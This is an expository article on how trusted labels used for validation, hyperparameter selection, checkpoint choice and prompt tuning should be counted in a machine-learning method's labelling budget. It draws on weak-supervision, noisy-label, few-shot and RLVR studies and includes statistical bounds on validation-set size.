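# Counting validation and hyperparameter-selection labels in the trusted-label budget

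## Trusted labels, weak labels and the validation set that goes uncounted

A classifier learns from examples paired with labels, such as a news article marked "sport" or a film review marked "positive". Reliable labels take time and often expertise to produce, so researchers have developed methods that learn mostly from labels that are easier to produce but contain many errors. They usually still use some reliable labels to choose settings or decide when to stop training, but often leave these out when they report how much labelling a method needs. A method's trusted-label budget counts all the reliable labels it uses before its final test, for any purpose.

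*WRENCH* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 120 variants of such methods on 22 datasets, focusing on methods that "do not require any labeled data". In one of the datasets, AGNews, the task is to sort news articles into four topics, and the weak labels come from nine keyword rules. *WRENCH* reports that a single rule applies to about 10% of the articles on average and is right about 82% of the time when it does. A majority vote of the rules gets 63.8% of the test articles right. The best method trained on the rules' output gets 88.2%, against 91.4% for the best model trained on correct labels for all 96,000 training articles. On a quick reading, the nine rules seem to replace 96,000 labels with a loss of about three percentage points.

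The appendix on implementation shows, however, that Zhang and colleagues stopped training early based on the score on a separate validation set, which for AGNews holds 12,000 correctly labelled articles. They used the same set to pick hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate. COSINE, the method behind the 88.2%, retrains a language model on the model's own predictions, and its search grid has 72 combinations of hyperparameters. At three runs each, choosing one combination takes 216 training runs, which Zhang and colleagues compared using the 12,000 labels.

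Elsewhere Zhang and colleagues make the narrower claim that they train the final model without observing any ground-truth training labels. That is true, but it doesn't mean they need no labelled data. Relying on labelled validation data isn't limited to one benchmark, either. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out that the original papers on COSINE and a similar method, BOND, also used correctly labelled validation examples for early stopping, although both methods appear to need only weak labels.

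### Two kinds of label and three sets of data

A weak label is a cheap label that is often wrong. It may come from a keyword rule, a knowledge base, a crowd worker or a weaker model. In programmatic weak supervision, the branch that WRENCH covers, people write small programs called labelling functions, each of which labels only some of the examples. A "label model" (majority voting is the simplest) merges the outputs into one label per example, and an "end model" then trains on the merged labels.

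A trusted label is one that everyone agrees to treat as correct for a given purpose. Papers also call such labels clean, gold or ground-truth. "Trusted" is a little safer, because human annotators make mistakes too, and a label good enough for choosing between two models may not be good enough for certifying one.

Developers normally divide their data into three sets. They use the training set to fit the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They use the validation set to compare hyperparameters or checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. They use the test set for the final score, and it should not influence any earlier decision. In weak supervision, the training labels are weak and the test labels are trusted. The validation labels could be either, and in the benchmark above they are trusted.

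Suppose a developer trains on weak labels and ends up with K candidate models. The developer usually scores each one on the validation set and keeps the most accurate. This doesn't use the validation labels to update any weights, but the choice of model depends on them, and a different set of labels might have led to a different choice. A selection label is a trusted label used to choose between models in this way. Zhu and colleagues define model selection just as broadly, as the search for the best hyperparameters on a validation set, including the stopping time.

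### Why the stopping point matters more when labels are wrong

A large network trained for a long time on correct labels often still does well on new data, even when it has more parameters than training examples, but training goes differently when many labels are wrong. In *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025) trained a standard image network on partly mislabelled data. Its test error fell to a minimum, then rose and settled at a higher level. After the minimum, the network began to fit the mislabelled examples in earnest, which damaged what it had already learned. Its predictions for more than half of the correctly labelled training examples were no longer stable from one pass over the data to the next.

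The usual explanation goes back to *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017). They trained networks on handwritten digits and small photographs, and on versions of the same data with the images or labels replaced by random noise. In one experiment, they trained a network for a single pass over the data from each of 100 random starting states. On real data, the network classified many examples correctly nearly every time and others incorrectly nearly every time. On the noise data, examples differed much less in how often the network classified them correctly. Arpit and colleagues take this as evidence that real data contain simple patterns shared by many examples, which a network learns first, whereas it has to fit noise later, more or less one example at a time.

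In a mislabelled dataset, the correct labels follow a pattern and the wrong ones are mostly exceptions to it. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) reports that early in training, a network predicts the true label even for many of the examples whose given label is wrong, so its predictions are more accurate than the labels it is learning from. Later in training, it loses this advantage because it reproduces the wrong labels.

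In *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) derive a network's accuracy at the end of training in an idealised case. They assume that label errors depend only on an example's true class, and that the training set is large enough to represent the inputs well but small enough for the network to fit every label. The network then reproduces the errors on new data at the same rate, so if a share ε of the labels is wrong, its accuracy against correct labels is about 1 − ε. With 40% of the labels wrong, that is about 60%. An earlier checkpoint from the same run is not limited to this accuracy. By comparison, the three best methods on AGNews in WRENCH are within 0.1 percentage points of one another. Where label noise is heavy, the choice of checkpoint can easily change a result more than the choice of method.

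Most of this evidence comes from labels that researchers corrupted at random, but real annotators don't make errors at random. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) used labels collected from human annotators for the same kind of photographs, and found that networks memorise human errors more readily than artificial ones at the same noise level. People tend to mislabel images that are ambiguous or misleading, so their errors are more patterned. If anything, the experiments with artificial errors understate the problem.

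The training labels give a developer no obvious warning that the minimum has passed, since the model's fit to them can go on improving while it memorises errors. A set of trusted labels shows the turn directly, which is why a validation set is worth so much here. (There are attempts to do without one: Yuan and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no held-out labels, and Chen and colleagues argue for validating on noisy labels.)

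### How many labels the usual validation sets hold

Zhang and colleagues list the size of every split in their benchmark. Five of the classification datasets illustrate the range. The last column is the size of the validation set divided by the number of classes.

| Dataset | Task | Classes | Weakly labelled training examples | Trusted validation labels | Validation labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
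| AGNews | News topic | 4 | 96,000 | 12,000 | 3,000 |
| IMDb | Film-review sentiment | 2 | 20,000 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| TREC | Type of question | 6 | 4,965 | 500 | 83 |
| SemEval | Relation between two nouns | 9 | 1,749 | 200 | 22 |
| YouTube | Comment spam | 2 | 1,586 | 120 | 60 |

Zhu and colleagues, who reused eight of the WRENCH datasets, list 178 validation examples for SemEval, about 20 per class, instead of 200. The validation column totals 52,435 examples across all 22 datasets. In the eight word-tagging datasets, each example is a whole sequence with a label on every word, so the total understates the annotation effort.

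In BC5CDR, a collection of biomedical texts, the validation set used to choose the model is as large as the training set, at 500 examples each. Spouse, where the task is to find mentions of married couples in the news, has no trusted labels for its training set, so WRENCH can't give a fully supervised score for it. Weak supervision is meant for this situation, yet Spouse comes with a validation set of 2,811 examples.

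Research on noisy image labels has a similar problem. The standard benchmark is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Researchers deliberately corrupt some of the training labels and test how well a method performs despite the errors. Chen and colleagues object that many earlier experiments used "the 10k clean samples" to tune hyperparameters, which they write may not be practical because the field assumes that few clean samples are available. The official CIFAR-10 test set also contains 10,000 images. If those are the images in question, researchers used the same labels to choose the settings and to measure the result, which inflates the final score as well as hiding how many trusted labels were used.

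Validation labels are easy to leave uncounted because benchmark datasets usually come with trusted labels. Experimenters hide or corrupt the training labels to imitate a project that lacks trusted ones, but they leave the validation labels alone. These labels are free for the experimenter, but a real project would have to pay for them. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) is stricter and tunes its classifiers on noisy validation labels, because a clean set would itself require manual labelling. Even there, the settings of the detection methods proved hard to tune without correct labels, and the study briefly tries a small validation subset that includes corrected labels.

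### Three meanings of "few-shot"

The same problem arose in research on language models. "Few-shot" learning means learning a task from a handful of labelled examples, but by 2021 researchers were applying the term to experiments that used very different amounts of labelled data. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) distinguished three settings in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*.

They start from the quantity that a developer would like to minimise. A learning algorithm A covers everything decided before training: the model's architecture, the hyperparameters and, for a language model, the prompt, which is the wording that presents the task. Random factors R, such as the order of the training examples, also affect the outcome. The expected loss of A is its average error on unseen examples D_val after learning from a training set D_train:

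EL(A, R) = E[ L( A(D_train, R); D_val ) ]

The average runs over different draws of both sets. Nobody can compute it exactly, and the three settings differ in which data a developer may use to estimate it.

- In multi-distribution few-shot learning, the developer has many small training and validation sets from many different but related tasks. The algorithm is chosen on those tasks and then meets a new one with only a few examples.
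- In tuned few-shot learning, there is one task and only a few training examples, but a large validation set guides the choice of algorithm.
- In true few-shot learning, there is one task and a small training set, and every choice has to come out of that small set.

Perez and colleagues place well-known results in the tuned setting. The developers of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, tried prompts with different phrasings and numbers of examples to raise validation accuracy. ADAPET's developers used validation performance to choose the prompt, the stopping point and other settings. Some other groups said they had used no validation set and had chosen their hyperparameters by educated guess. Perez and colleagues doubt that this makes the methods truly few-shot, because it's unclear how anybody could have designed such sophisticated algorithms without looking at validation scores.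 Choosing the settings on other datasets moves a method into the multi-distribution setting, which isn't truly few-shot either. After removing the large validation sets, Perez and colleagues concluded that earlier work had significantly overestimated what language models can do with a few examples.

They also argue that, because anyone with a large validation set could train on it, a fair comparison sets a tuned few-shot method against ordinary supervised learning on the same total amount of data, |D_train| + |D_val|. A method that trains on 32 examples and tunes on 500 should therefore be compared with a supervised model trained on 532 labels, which is a much stronger baseline than one trained on 32.

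Perez and colleagues wrote the rule for language models, but it also applies to weak supervision, where there are no trusted training labels and the validation set makes up the whole total. For AGNews, the right comparison is a gold-only baseline, a model trained only on the 12,000 validation labels, so that it uses as many trusted labels as the weakly supervised method. The 91.4% in WRENCH comes from a model trained on the labels of all 96,000 training articles, which makes it a ceiling rather than a matched baseline. Zhu and colleagues later ran the missing comparison, and most of the weakly supervised methods did poorly.

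The supervised model also needs a learning rate and a stopping point, and if it trains on every label in the total, none are left for choosing those settings. Its developer must either set some labels aside for validation or fix the settings in advance without looking at scores on the task. Giving the model an extra validation set that isn't counted in the total would repeat the original mistake in the supervised model's favor.

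## Where trusted labels enter a training pipeline, and how to count them

Developers use trusted labels both before and after they compare models on a validation set. Perez and colleagues recommend counting every example that helped to decide any aspect of learning, including the prompt, the training objective and the model's architecture. These uses differ in what the label changes and in whether the same final model could have existed without it. Often it could, since a developer who picks one of ten trained models at random might pick the one that validation would have selected. But the labels still cost money, and without them the developer wouldn't know which model to keep.

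### Rules, prompts and hyperparameters

In programmatic weak supervision, trusted labels may first be used to write the labelling functions. Someone reads a few dozen labelled articles, notices that "quarterback" almost always means sport, and writes a rule that labels thousands of articles. The trusted labels then affect the weak labels and, through them, the model's weights. Someone who knows the sport could write the same rule without seeing any labels, and it would then add nothing to the budget. If the rule's writer did consult labelled examples, as happened with the BoxWRENCH benchmark, those examples count toward the budget.

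Labels used to choose a prompt can raise a model's reported accuracy without changing its weights. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to captions, became known for classifying photographs "zero-shot", meaning without labelled examples of the task. Perez and colleagues noticed in CLIP's published code that its developers had tuned the prompts and class names on the training set of ImageNet, which holds 1.28 million labelled photographs. The developers credited prompt tuning alone with a 5% gain in accuracy.

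In hyperparameter selection, the developer uses the validation labels to choose among trained models. In a grid search like the one for COSINE, the developer trains all 72 combinations regardless of the validation labels, so the chosen model exists before anyone looks at the validation set. Other search programs use the scores of early trials to choose what to try next, so the labels also affect which models get trained.

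### Learning a weight for each example

Some methods for learning from noisy labels use trusted labels much more directly. In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) give every training example a weight, so that mislabelled examples count for less. They treat the weights as hyperparameters, and the best weights are those that produce the lowest loss on a small, clean "validation" set after training. Finding the best weights exactly would mean training a network for every set of weights, so they estimate new weights at each training step.

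Let θ be the network's current parameters, f_i(θ) its loss on noisy training example i, and v_j(θ) its loss on trusted example j. With a learning rate α and a batch of m trusted examples, one step goes like this:

1. Make a trial update. Give each noisy example in the batch a provisional weight ε_i, and work out where a training step would lead: θ′(ε) = θ − α Σ_i ε_i ∇f_i(θ).
2. Compute the average loss on the trusted examples at that point: V(ε) = (1/m) Σ_j v_j(θ′(ε)).
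3. Differentiate V with respect to each weight at ε = 0. This gives ∂V/∂ε_i = −α g · ∇f_i(θ), where g is the average gradient of the trusted examples.
4. Flip the sign and clip negative values to zero: u_i = max(−∂V/∂ε_i, 0).
5. Normalise, so that the weights sum to one: w_i = u_i / Σ_k u_k. (If every u_k is zero, all the weights stay at zero.)
6. Throw away the trial update, and take the real step from θ using the weights w_i.

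The provisional weights start at zero, so the trial update doesn't move the network. The method computes how the trusted loss would change if one weight rose slightly. The dot product in step 3 is positive when a noisy example pulls the parameters in the same direction as the trusted examples, and negative when it pulls against them. Suppose three images have dot products of 2, 1 and −3. After clipping and normalising, their weights are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so the third image, which is probably mislabelled, has no effect on the step.

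Ren and colleagues call the trusted examples a validation set, but these examples supply a training signal. Changing a trusted label changes g, and therefore the weights and the network's next parameters. They also prove that, with a small enough learning rate and the whole trusted set in every batch, the loss on the trusted set never rises from one step to the next, which is how a training loss behaves. The trusted labels influenced every update (60,000 of them in one set of experiments), so training realistically couldn't have produced this network without them, whereas a grid search might have produced its winning model without any trusted labels.

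The signal is limited, though. Each step mixes gradients from a mostly noisy training batch, so the trusted examples mainly serve to select among directions that the noisy ones already provide. Ren and colleagues think the clean set acts more like a regulariser, which keeps a network from fitting its data too closely, than like a source of data. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, cutting the clean set to 15 images lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points, and going beyond 100 images brought no further gain.

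They also compared reweighting with other ways of using the same clean labels, which many papers don't do. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels corrupted and 1,000 clean images available, reweighting reached 86.9% accuracy. A network trained on the clean images alone reached 46.6%, and one trained on the noisy data and then fine-tuned on the clean images reached 78.7%. Reweighting therefore keeps its advantage over both when the trusted labels are counted. However, a baseline that assigned weights at random and used no trusted labels reached 86.1%, so the 1,000 labels added less than one percentage point over random weighting. On CIFAR-100, they added about three.

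*Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes a later method by Shu and colleagues that uses a clean validation set to learn a function that turns an example's training loss into a weight. The trusted labels influence the network slightly less directly, but they are still a training signal.

### Stopping, thresholds and the choice of method

A developer usually chooses a stopping point after the training run has produced all its checkpoints. Validation labels only determine which checkpoint to keep, and without them the developer would probably keep the last. They can help a lot when a network is memorising wrong labels, but *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a less clear benefit for language models fine-tuned on mathematics. More validation data led to better choices of checkpoint, though the paper did not resolve whether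 the chosen checkpoints were any better than the final one.

A decision threshold turns a model's score into a yes or no, for example whether a recording contains a rare bird. Changing the threshold changes which cases the system flags without changing the model's weights. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review, says that thresholds and stopping rules need validation labels. In the studies it covers, these labels are "almost never counted against the reported budget". The review proposes that researchers report training and validation budgets separately.

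The last choice is which method to publish, and labels used here are the easiest to miss. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) compared 16 rules for deciding when to stop training without using clean labels or held-out data. Nine were versions of Label Wave, which Yuan and colleagues proposed. To find the best rule, the study ranked all 16 by their loss on clean labels from half of the test set. The paper acknowledges that it used labels to choose a label-free rule. Applying that rule requires no trusted labels, but someone who had to find it among the 16 might well have needed them. The study did not try ranking the rules on noisy labels, which a practitioner could have done.

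### Counting each label once

Let U_1 to U_k be the sets of trusted examples that a developer used for each purpose, including training. The trusted-label budget B is the number of distinct examples in their union:

B = | U_1 ∪ U_2 ∪ … ∪ U_k |

Suppose a developer reads 50 labelled examples to write rules, then uses 200 others to choose hyperparameters, decide when to stop training, and set a threshold. The budget is 250 labels, because each label only has to be collected once, however often it is used. In their reweighting experiments, Ren and colleagues used 1,000 clean images to guide tens of thousands of updates, and these still count as 1,000 labels. They also set aside 5,000 images for monitoring training and tuning the baselines, but they corrupted those labels in the same way as the training labels, so none of them count towards the budget.

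B measures how many labels a developer used, which can be far more than necessary. CLIP's developers might have found the same prompts with a small fraction of ImageNet. B also doesn't measure how trustworthy a choice is. Making a hundred decisions with the same 200 labels gives the same B as making one, but the later decisions increasingly reflect the quirks of those 200 examples.

Labels used only to compute the final score don't count toward B, because the model would be the same without them. Projects still have to pay for these labels, but they would need them to test any method. Test labels do count once they guide a choice. For example, a developer who scores ten checkpoints on the test set and reports the best has used the test labels to select a model, so those labels belong in B. The reported score will also tend to be too high, since the highest of ten scores is usually partly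 due to luck.

It's hard to say in general how much selecting checkpoints on test data affects results. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks a language model's answers and rewards the correct ones. It reports that most papers in the field don't specify how they chose their checkpoints. Picking the best checkpoint for each benchmark, instead of one at a fixed point in training, added 1.98 points on average for the baselines and 1.71 for the new methods. Using a single best checkpoint for all the benchmarks scored 0.52 points lower on average than picking one for each. Some of the gain may be real improvement, and the main conclusions held, but several methods less than a point apart changed order. *JaxNaviSim* (2026), a simulator for ship navigation, found a smaller effect. It first chose checkpoints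 on the test data, then repeated the comparison, selecting on October data and reporting on November and December. On the same November and December episodes, the original choices scored only 0.19 percentage points higher on average, although the largest difference was 1.15. Separating selection from reporting is easy when validation tasks are available. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) chose its checkpoints on separate validation tasks and used the benchmark scores only for reporting.

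Counting selection labels changes how a method compares with a gold-only baseline, and it rules out any claim to need no trusted labels. It doesn't change the ranking of methods that all use the same clean set, so it is reasonable to object to counting them. *CAVA* (2026), which learns from labels naming a class that an image does not belong to, argues that holding out a small clean set is standard practice and that every baseline with tunable hyperparameters implicitly relies on one. It also reports a comparison with a gold-only baseline. With 2,000 trusted labels as a validation set, *CAVA* reached 91.6% on CIFAR-10, whereas a network trained from scratch on the same 2,000 labels reached 71.5%. Even with 10,000 labels, direct training reached only 88.8%. A network that started from pretrained features would probably need fewer labels, but *CAVA* clearly outperforms training from scratch.

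### Disputed entries

How to count labels that somebody else used is less clear. Perez and colleagues advise against taking hyperparameters from earlier work that tuned them on the same benchmark, because the new method then benefits indirectly from the old validation labels. This is easy to do by accident. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) simulates a program that decides which administrative texts a person should read, and charges the program for every label it buys. But its regression uses a regularisation strength from an earlier version of the study, which chose it using the full sample. The paper also gives results for every other value it considered, so readers can check how much the choice matters, and other researchers could do the same.

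Practitioners usually have settings from earlier tasks to start from. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, Schick and Schütze (2021) used three academic datasets to work out best practices for PET, a method that combines written instructions with a few labelled examples. They then applied PET to RAFT, a set of 11 real-world tasks with no labelled development sets, and it performed close to non-expert humans on seven of them. Perez and colleagues would call this multi-distribution learning, since labels from other tasks shaped the settings. Yet anyone with a new task could adopt the same settings without labelling more examples to choose them.

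That suggests counting labels from the target task in B, even if an earlier team used them, because a project with a truly new task would have no earlier team to borrow from. Labels from other tasks stay out of B, but the paper should list them next to it.

When one tuning run serves many tasks, both kinds of label can be involved. *Flamingo* (2022), which presents a model that handles images and text, warns that tuning "implicitly increases the number of shots". It therefore tunes a single set of evaluation settings jointly on the validation data of several development benchmarks, and uses it almost everywhere. The tuning labels include some from the target task only if that task is one of the development benchmarks. A developer might also divide the run's label count among all the tasks, which is fair if people will reuse the settings for that many tasks.

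In weak-to-strong generalization experiments, a small model learns from trusted labels and then produces weak labels for a larger model. If the small model stands in for human supervisors, its training labels represent what the supervisors already know, so it would be odd to count them. If someone proposes the pipeline as a way to save on labelling, they should count, because the developer could have trained the large model on them directly. In both cases, trusted labels used to tune the large model count, including those Burns and colleagues used when they introduced the set-up in 2023.

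### The reasoning model trained on one example

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small language model for mathematics. Training on a single problem raised its score on the MATH500 benchmark from 36.0% to 73.6% and its average over six benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems instead raised that average to 35.9%.

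The single problem came from the same pool of 1,209. Wang and colleagues trained the model on the whole pool for 500 steps, recorded its success rate on each problem in each pass, and ranked the problems by the variance of that rate across passes. Checking whether the model has solved a problem requires the reference answer, so the ranking used 1,209 trusted labels. The problem behind the headline result ranked thirteenth. They chose it after training on several candidates one at a time and testing the resulting models on benchmarks.

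They also saved a checkpoint every 20 steps. By default, they report the one with the best average on the same six benchmarks that provide the final scores. These benchmarks contain 1,547 problems in total.

| Use | Trusted labels |
|---|---|
| Training the model | 1 (from the pool) |
| Ranking the candidate problems | 1,209 (the pool) |
| Comparing the highly ranked candidates | 530 (MATH500 and AIME 2024, two of the six benchmarks) |
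| Choosing the checkpoint | 1,547 (all six benchmarks) |
| Distinct labels, if the pool and the benchmarks don't overlap | 2,756 |

The model trained on the full pool has the same budget, because it learned from the 1,209 problems and its checkpoint was chosen for scoring best on the 1,547. The headline result is therefore a tie in accuracy between two models that used the same number of trusted labels. It isn't evidence that one label is enough, but it's still a striking finding about how little training data RLVR needs. Wang and colleagues present it as an observation about RLVR, not as a better method.

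Much of the finding would probably hold under a stricter protocol. The headline run's best checkpoint was its last, at step 2,000, so keeping the final checkpoint would have given the same model. The full-pool run peaked at step 1,560, so if anything the selection rule helped the baseline. The choice of problem also doesn't explain much, since the top-ranked problem, which can be identified without benchmark tests, gave an average of 35.0%.

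Even ranking the problems may have been mostly unnecessary. Of the 14 problems that Wang and colleagues tried individually, 12 raised the MATH500 score by between 28 and 38 points. The other two had a wrong reference answer or were too hard for the model. So almost any usable problem brings most of the gain, and choosing well can add up to ten points more. On a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, 16 randomly chosen problems matched the top-ranked one, averaging 40.2% against 42.8% for the full pool. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also tried random examples and found that the choice had limited impact, although training on one example worked well only where the model already suited the task.

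A good part of the improvement doesn't depend on the one training label. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the small model just for giving an answer that the program could read, right or wrong, its average score rose from 17.6% to 29.2%, about two thirds of the gain from rewarding correct answers to the same problem. Much of what the model learned was apparently how to format its answers.

A developer who does want to choose the training problems carefully can avoid labelling the whole pool. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection*, have the model attempt each unlabelled problem once and measure how far its internal activations move between the start and the end of its reasoning. They pick problems with large shifts that also differ from one another. This selection uses no trusted labels, because only the chosen problems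 need answers. Trained on 7 problems out of 350, and so on seven trusted labels, the same small model solved 62.7% of a held-out part of MATH500, compared with 53.7% for random choices and 66.0% for training on all 350. The held-out part has only 150 problems, so the lead over random choice is about 13 problems. Any labels used to choose the training settings would add to the seven.

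## How many labels a reliable choice needs

A label count doesn't show whether a developer had enough labels for the choices they made. A validation score is an average over a limited sample, so another sample of the same size would give a somewhat different score. On 150 examples, the size of the held-out set in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, a model that is right 60% of the time will typically score about four percentage points above or below that. Picking the best of several models usually takes far fewer labels than measuring exactly how good any of them is.

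### Estimating an accuracy

Let p be a model's true accuracy and p̂ its score on n validation examples, drawn at random and not used to train or choose the model. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often the two can be far apart:

P( |p̂ − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

To keep the chance of an error of ε or more below δ, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for n:

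n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. Estimating an accuracy to within five points takes about 740 labels, and to within one point about 18,400. By the same formula, the 12,000 validation labels for AGNews are enough to estimate an accuracy to within 1.2 points, and the 120 for YouTube only to within 12 points.

The inequality holds at any accuracy, so its label counts are conservative. For a model that is about 80% accurate, the usual normal approximation gives roughly 250 labels to estimate accuracy within five percentage points and 6,100 to estimate it within one.

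With k candidate models, a developer needs all k scores to be close to the truth at once. The chance that at least one score is off by ε or more is at most the sum of the chances for each score. This "union bound" multiplies the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality by k, so the requirement becomes n ≥ ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²). For 16 candidates and an error of five points, this requires about 1,290 labels. The number grows only with the logarithm of k, so the 72 combinations in the COSINE grid would need about 1,590 labels, and a thousand candidates about 2,120.

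Even if every score is within five points of its true value, the selected model could be almost ten points worse than the best candidate, because the best model might score five points too low and a worse one five points too high. Guaranteeing that the selected model is at most five points worse than the best of 16 candidates takes four times as many labels, about 5,170.

The bound can be extremely pessimistic, however. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, and the formula above allows only about 550 models if all their scores must be within one percentage point of their true accuracy. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) replaced Hoeffding's inequality with an exact calculation for models of typical accuracy, which raised the number to 257,397.

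### Choosing between models

A developer who only wants the better of two models can ignore every example that both get right or both get wrong, since it changes both scores equally. Suppose that model A is two points more accurate than model B, and that exactly one of them is right on 10% of examples. Then A alone is right on 6% and B alone on 4%. Write q for the share of examples on which they differ (0.10) and g for the true gap (0.02). When both models are scored on the same n examples, the measured gap has a standard error of √((q − g²)/n). The true gap equals 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, when

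n = 1.96² (q − g²) / g² ≈ 960

If the developer instead scores each model on its own sample, one model may get easier examples by chance, and that advantage doesn't cancel out. At 80% accuracy, meeting the same threshold takes about 3,070 labels per model, or 6,140 in total.

Even with 960 shared labels, the developer would detect the gap only about half the time, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below its true value as above it. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 1,950 labels. But somebody who has to pick one of the two models doesn't need a significant result. They can take whichever scores higher and will usually be right with far fewer labels. The table gives the chance of picking the better model when the two differ on 10% of examples and a coin toss settles ties.

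| Shared validation labels | True gap of 2 points | True gap of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67% | 87% |
| 100 | 74% | 95% |
| 250 | 84% | 99% |
| 500 | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 960 | 98% | over 99.9% |

A mistake also does little harm when the gap is small. With 250 labels and a gap of two points, the developer picks the worse model 16% of the time and loses two points when that happens, an average loss of about a third of a point.

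How much this helps depends on how similar the models are, and real models are quite similar. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, whereas models with the same accuracies but independent mistakes would have matched on 62%. They also found high similarity among the models in a large hyperparameter search on CIFAR-10, which is closer to what a developer does with a validation set.

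### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a developer trains ten models that all have a true accuracy of 80% and scores them on 100 validation examples. Each score has a standard error of four points. If the models make independent mistakes, the highest of the ten scores will be about 86% on average. The developer gains nothing by choosing the top-scoring model, which appears about six points better than it is. If each pair of models differs on only 10% of examples, the overestimate shrinks to about three and a half points. With 10,000 examples and independent mistakes, it would be about 0.6 points.

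The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that selection picks the model that best suits a particular sample, so that model's score on the sample is a biased estimate of its accuracy on other data.

A search can inflate its validation score and still choose a good setting. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) use "overtuning" for the separate problem of a search moving to a setting with a better validation score but worse true performance. They reanalysed hyperparameter searches from several large studies, leaving out those in which tuning barely improved test performance. About 60% of the remaining searches had no overtuning. In about 10%, the search ended with a setting worse than the default or the first one tried. The rates varied a lot between studies, and Schneider and colleagues are most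 concerned about small datasets.

Setting aside a second set of labels to make the final choice can lead to a worse model when labels are scarce. Schneider and colleagues describe an earlier study of 118 datasets in which holding out a separate selection set made the chosen models worse. Drawing a new training-validation split for each hyperparameter setting improved them.

### Choosing again in response to earlier scores

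The union bound assumes that the developer fixes all the candidates before seeing any scores. In practice, people look at the scores, think of an improvement, and test it on the same labels. Each new model then depends on the validation set, so the bound no longer applies.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) uses an attack on a machine-learning competition's leaderboard to show how misleading scores can become when submissions depend on earlier scores. Suppose the leaderboard uses 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels, and a contestant submits 400 sets of random guesses. The best set will score about 52%. The contestant then takes the sets that scored at least 50% and combines them by majority vote on each example. These sets match the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and voting combines their small advantages. The combined guesses score about 57%, although they are still random and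 would be right half the time on new examples. With k submissions and n hidden labels, this attack produces a gap of order √(k/n) between the leaderboard score and true accuracy, compared with √(log k / n) for submissions fixed in advance.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) describe the same contrast in terms of labels in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. If an analyst chooses m questions in advance, the number of labels needed to answer them all accurately grows with log m. If the questions can depend on earlier answers, and each answer is a plain average over the data, the number can grow in proportion to m, even with only one round of adaptation.

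Their main result is that much of the damage is avoidable. Adding a little random noise to each answer hides the quirks of individual examples, and the number of labels needed then grows roughly with √m. A more elaborate method, too slow for most real data, brings the growth close to logarithmic again. Blum and Hardt propose a simpler rule for competitions, called the Ladder. The leaderboard shows a contestant a new score only if it beats their previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Most submissions then reveal almost nothing about the hidden labels, and the leaderboard's error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however the contestant chooses the submissions. Developers who act only on clear improvements are following a similar rule.

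These are worst cases, and the evidence from real benchmarks is much more reassuring. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Researchers had spent almost a decade tuning models on the old test sets. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet images, but the order of the models hardly changed. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. If overfitting to the old test sets had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, since they came after the most tuning, but they lost the least.

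Recht and colleagues think the new images are slightly harder. They found that average ImageNet accuracy could vary by about 14 points depending on how consistently human raters had to agree on an image before it entered the test set. They acknowledge that their experiment can't rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount, though such overfitting would not affect which model a developer picks.

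Competitions on the platform Kaggle also show little evidence of substantial overfitting to reused labels. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) reached this conclusion by comparing public and final rankings in more than a hundred of them. Dwork and colleagues had earlier cited Kaggle competitions as clear evidence of such overfitting. Overfitting was probably limited partly because the models were similar, as Mania and colleagues argue, since a thousand variations on one design have far fewer chances to score well by luck than a thousand unrelated models.

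Relying on this with a small validation set would be a mistake, however. The original CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images and the ImageNet set has 50,000. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) mentions a much riskier case, the ARC Prize competition. By 2024, its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged the danger of overfitting.

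### Validation sets larger than the training set

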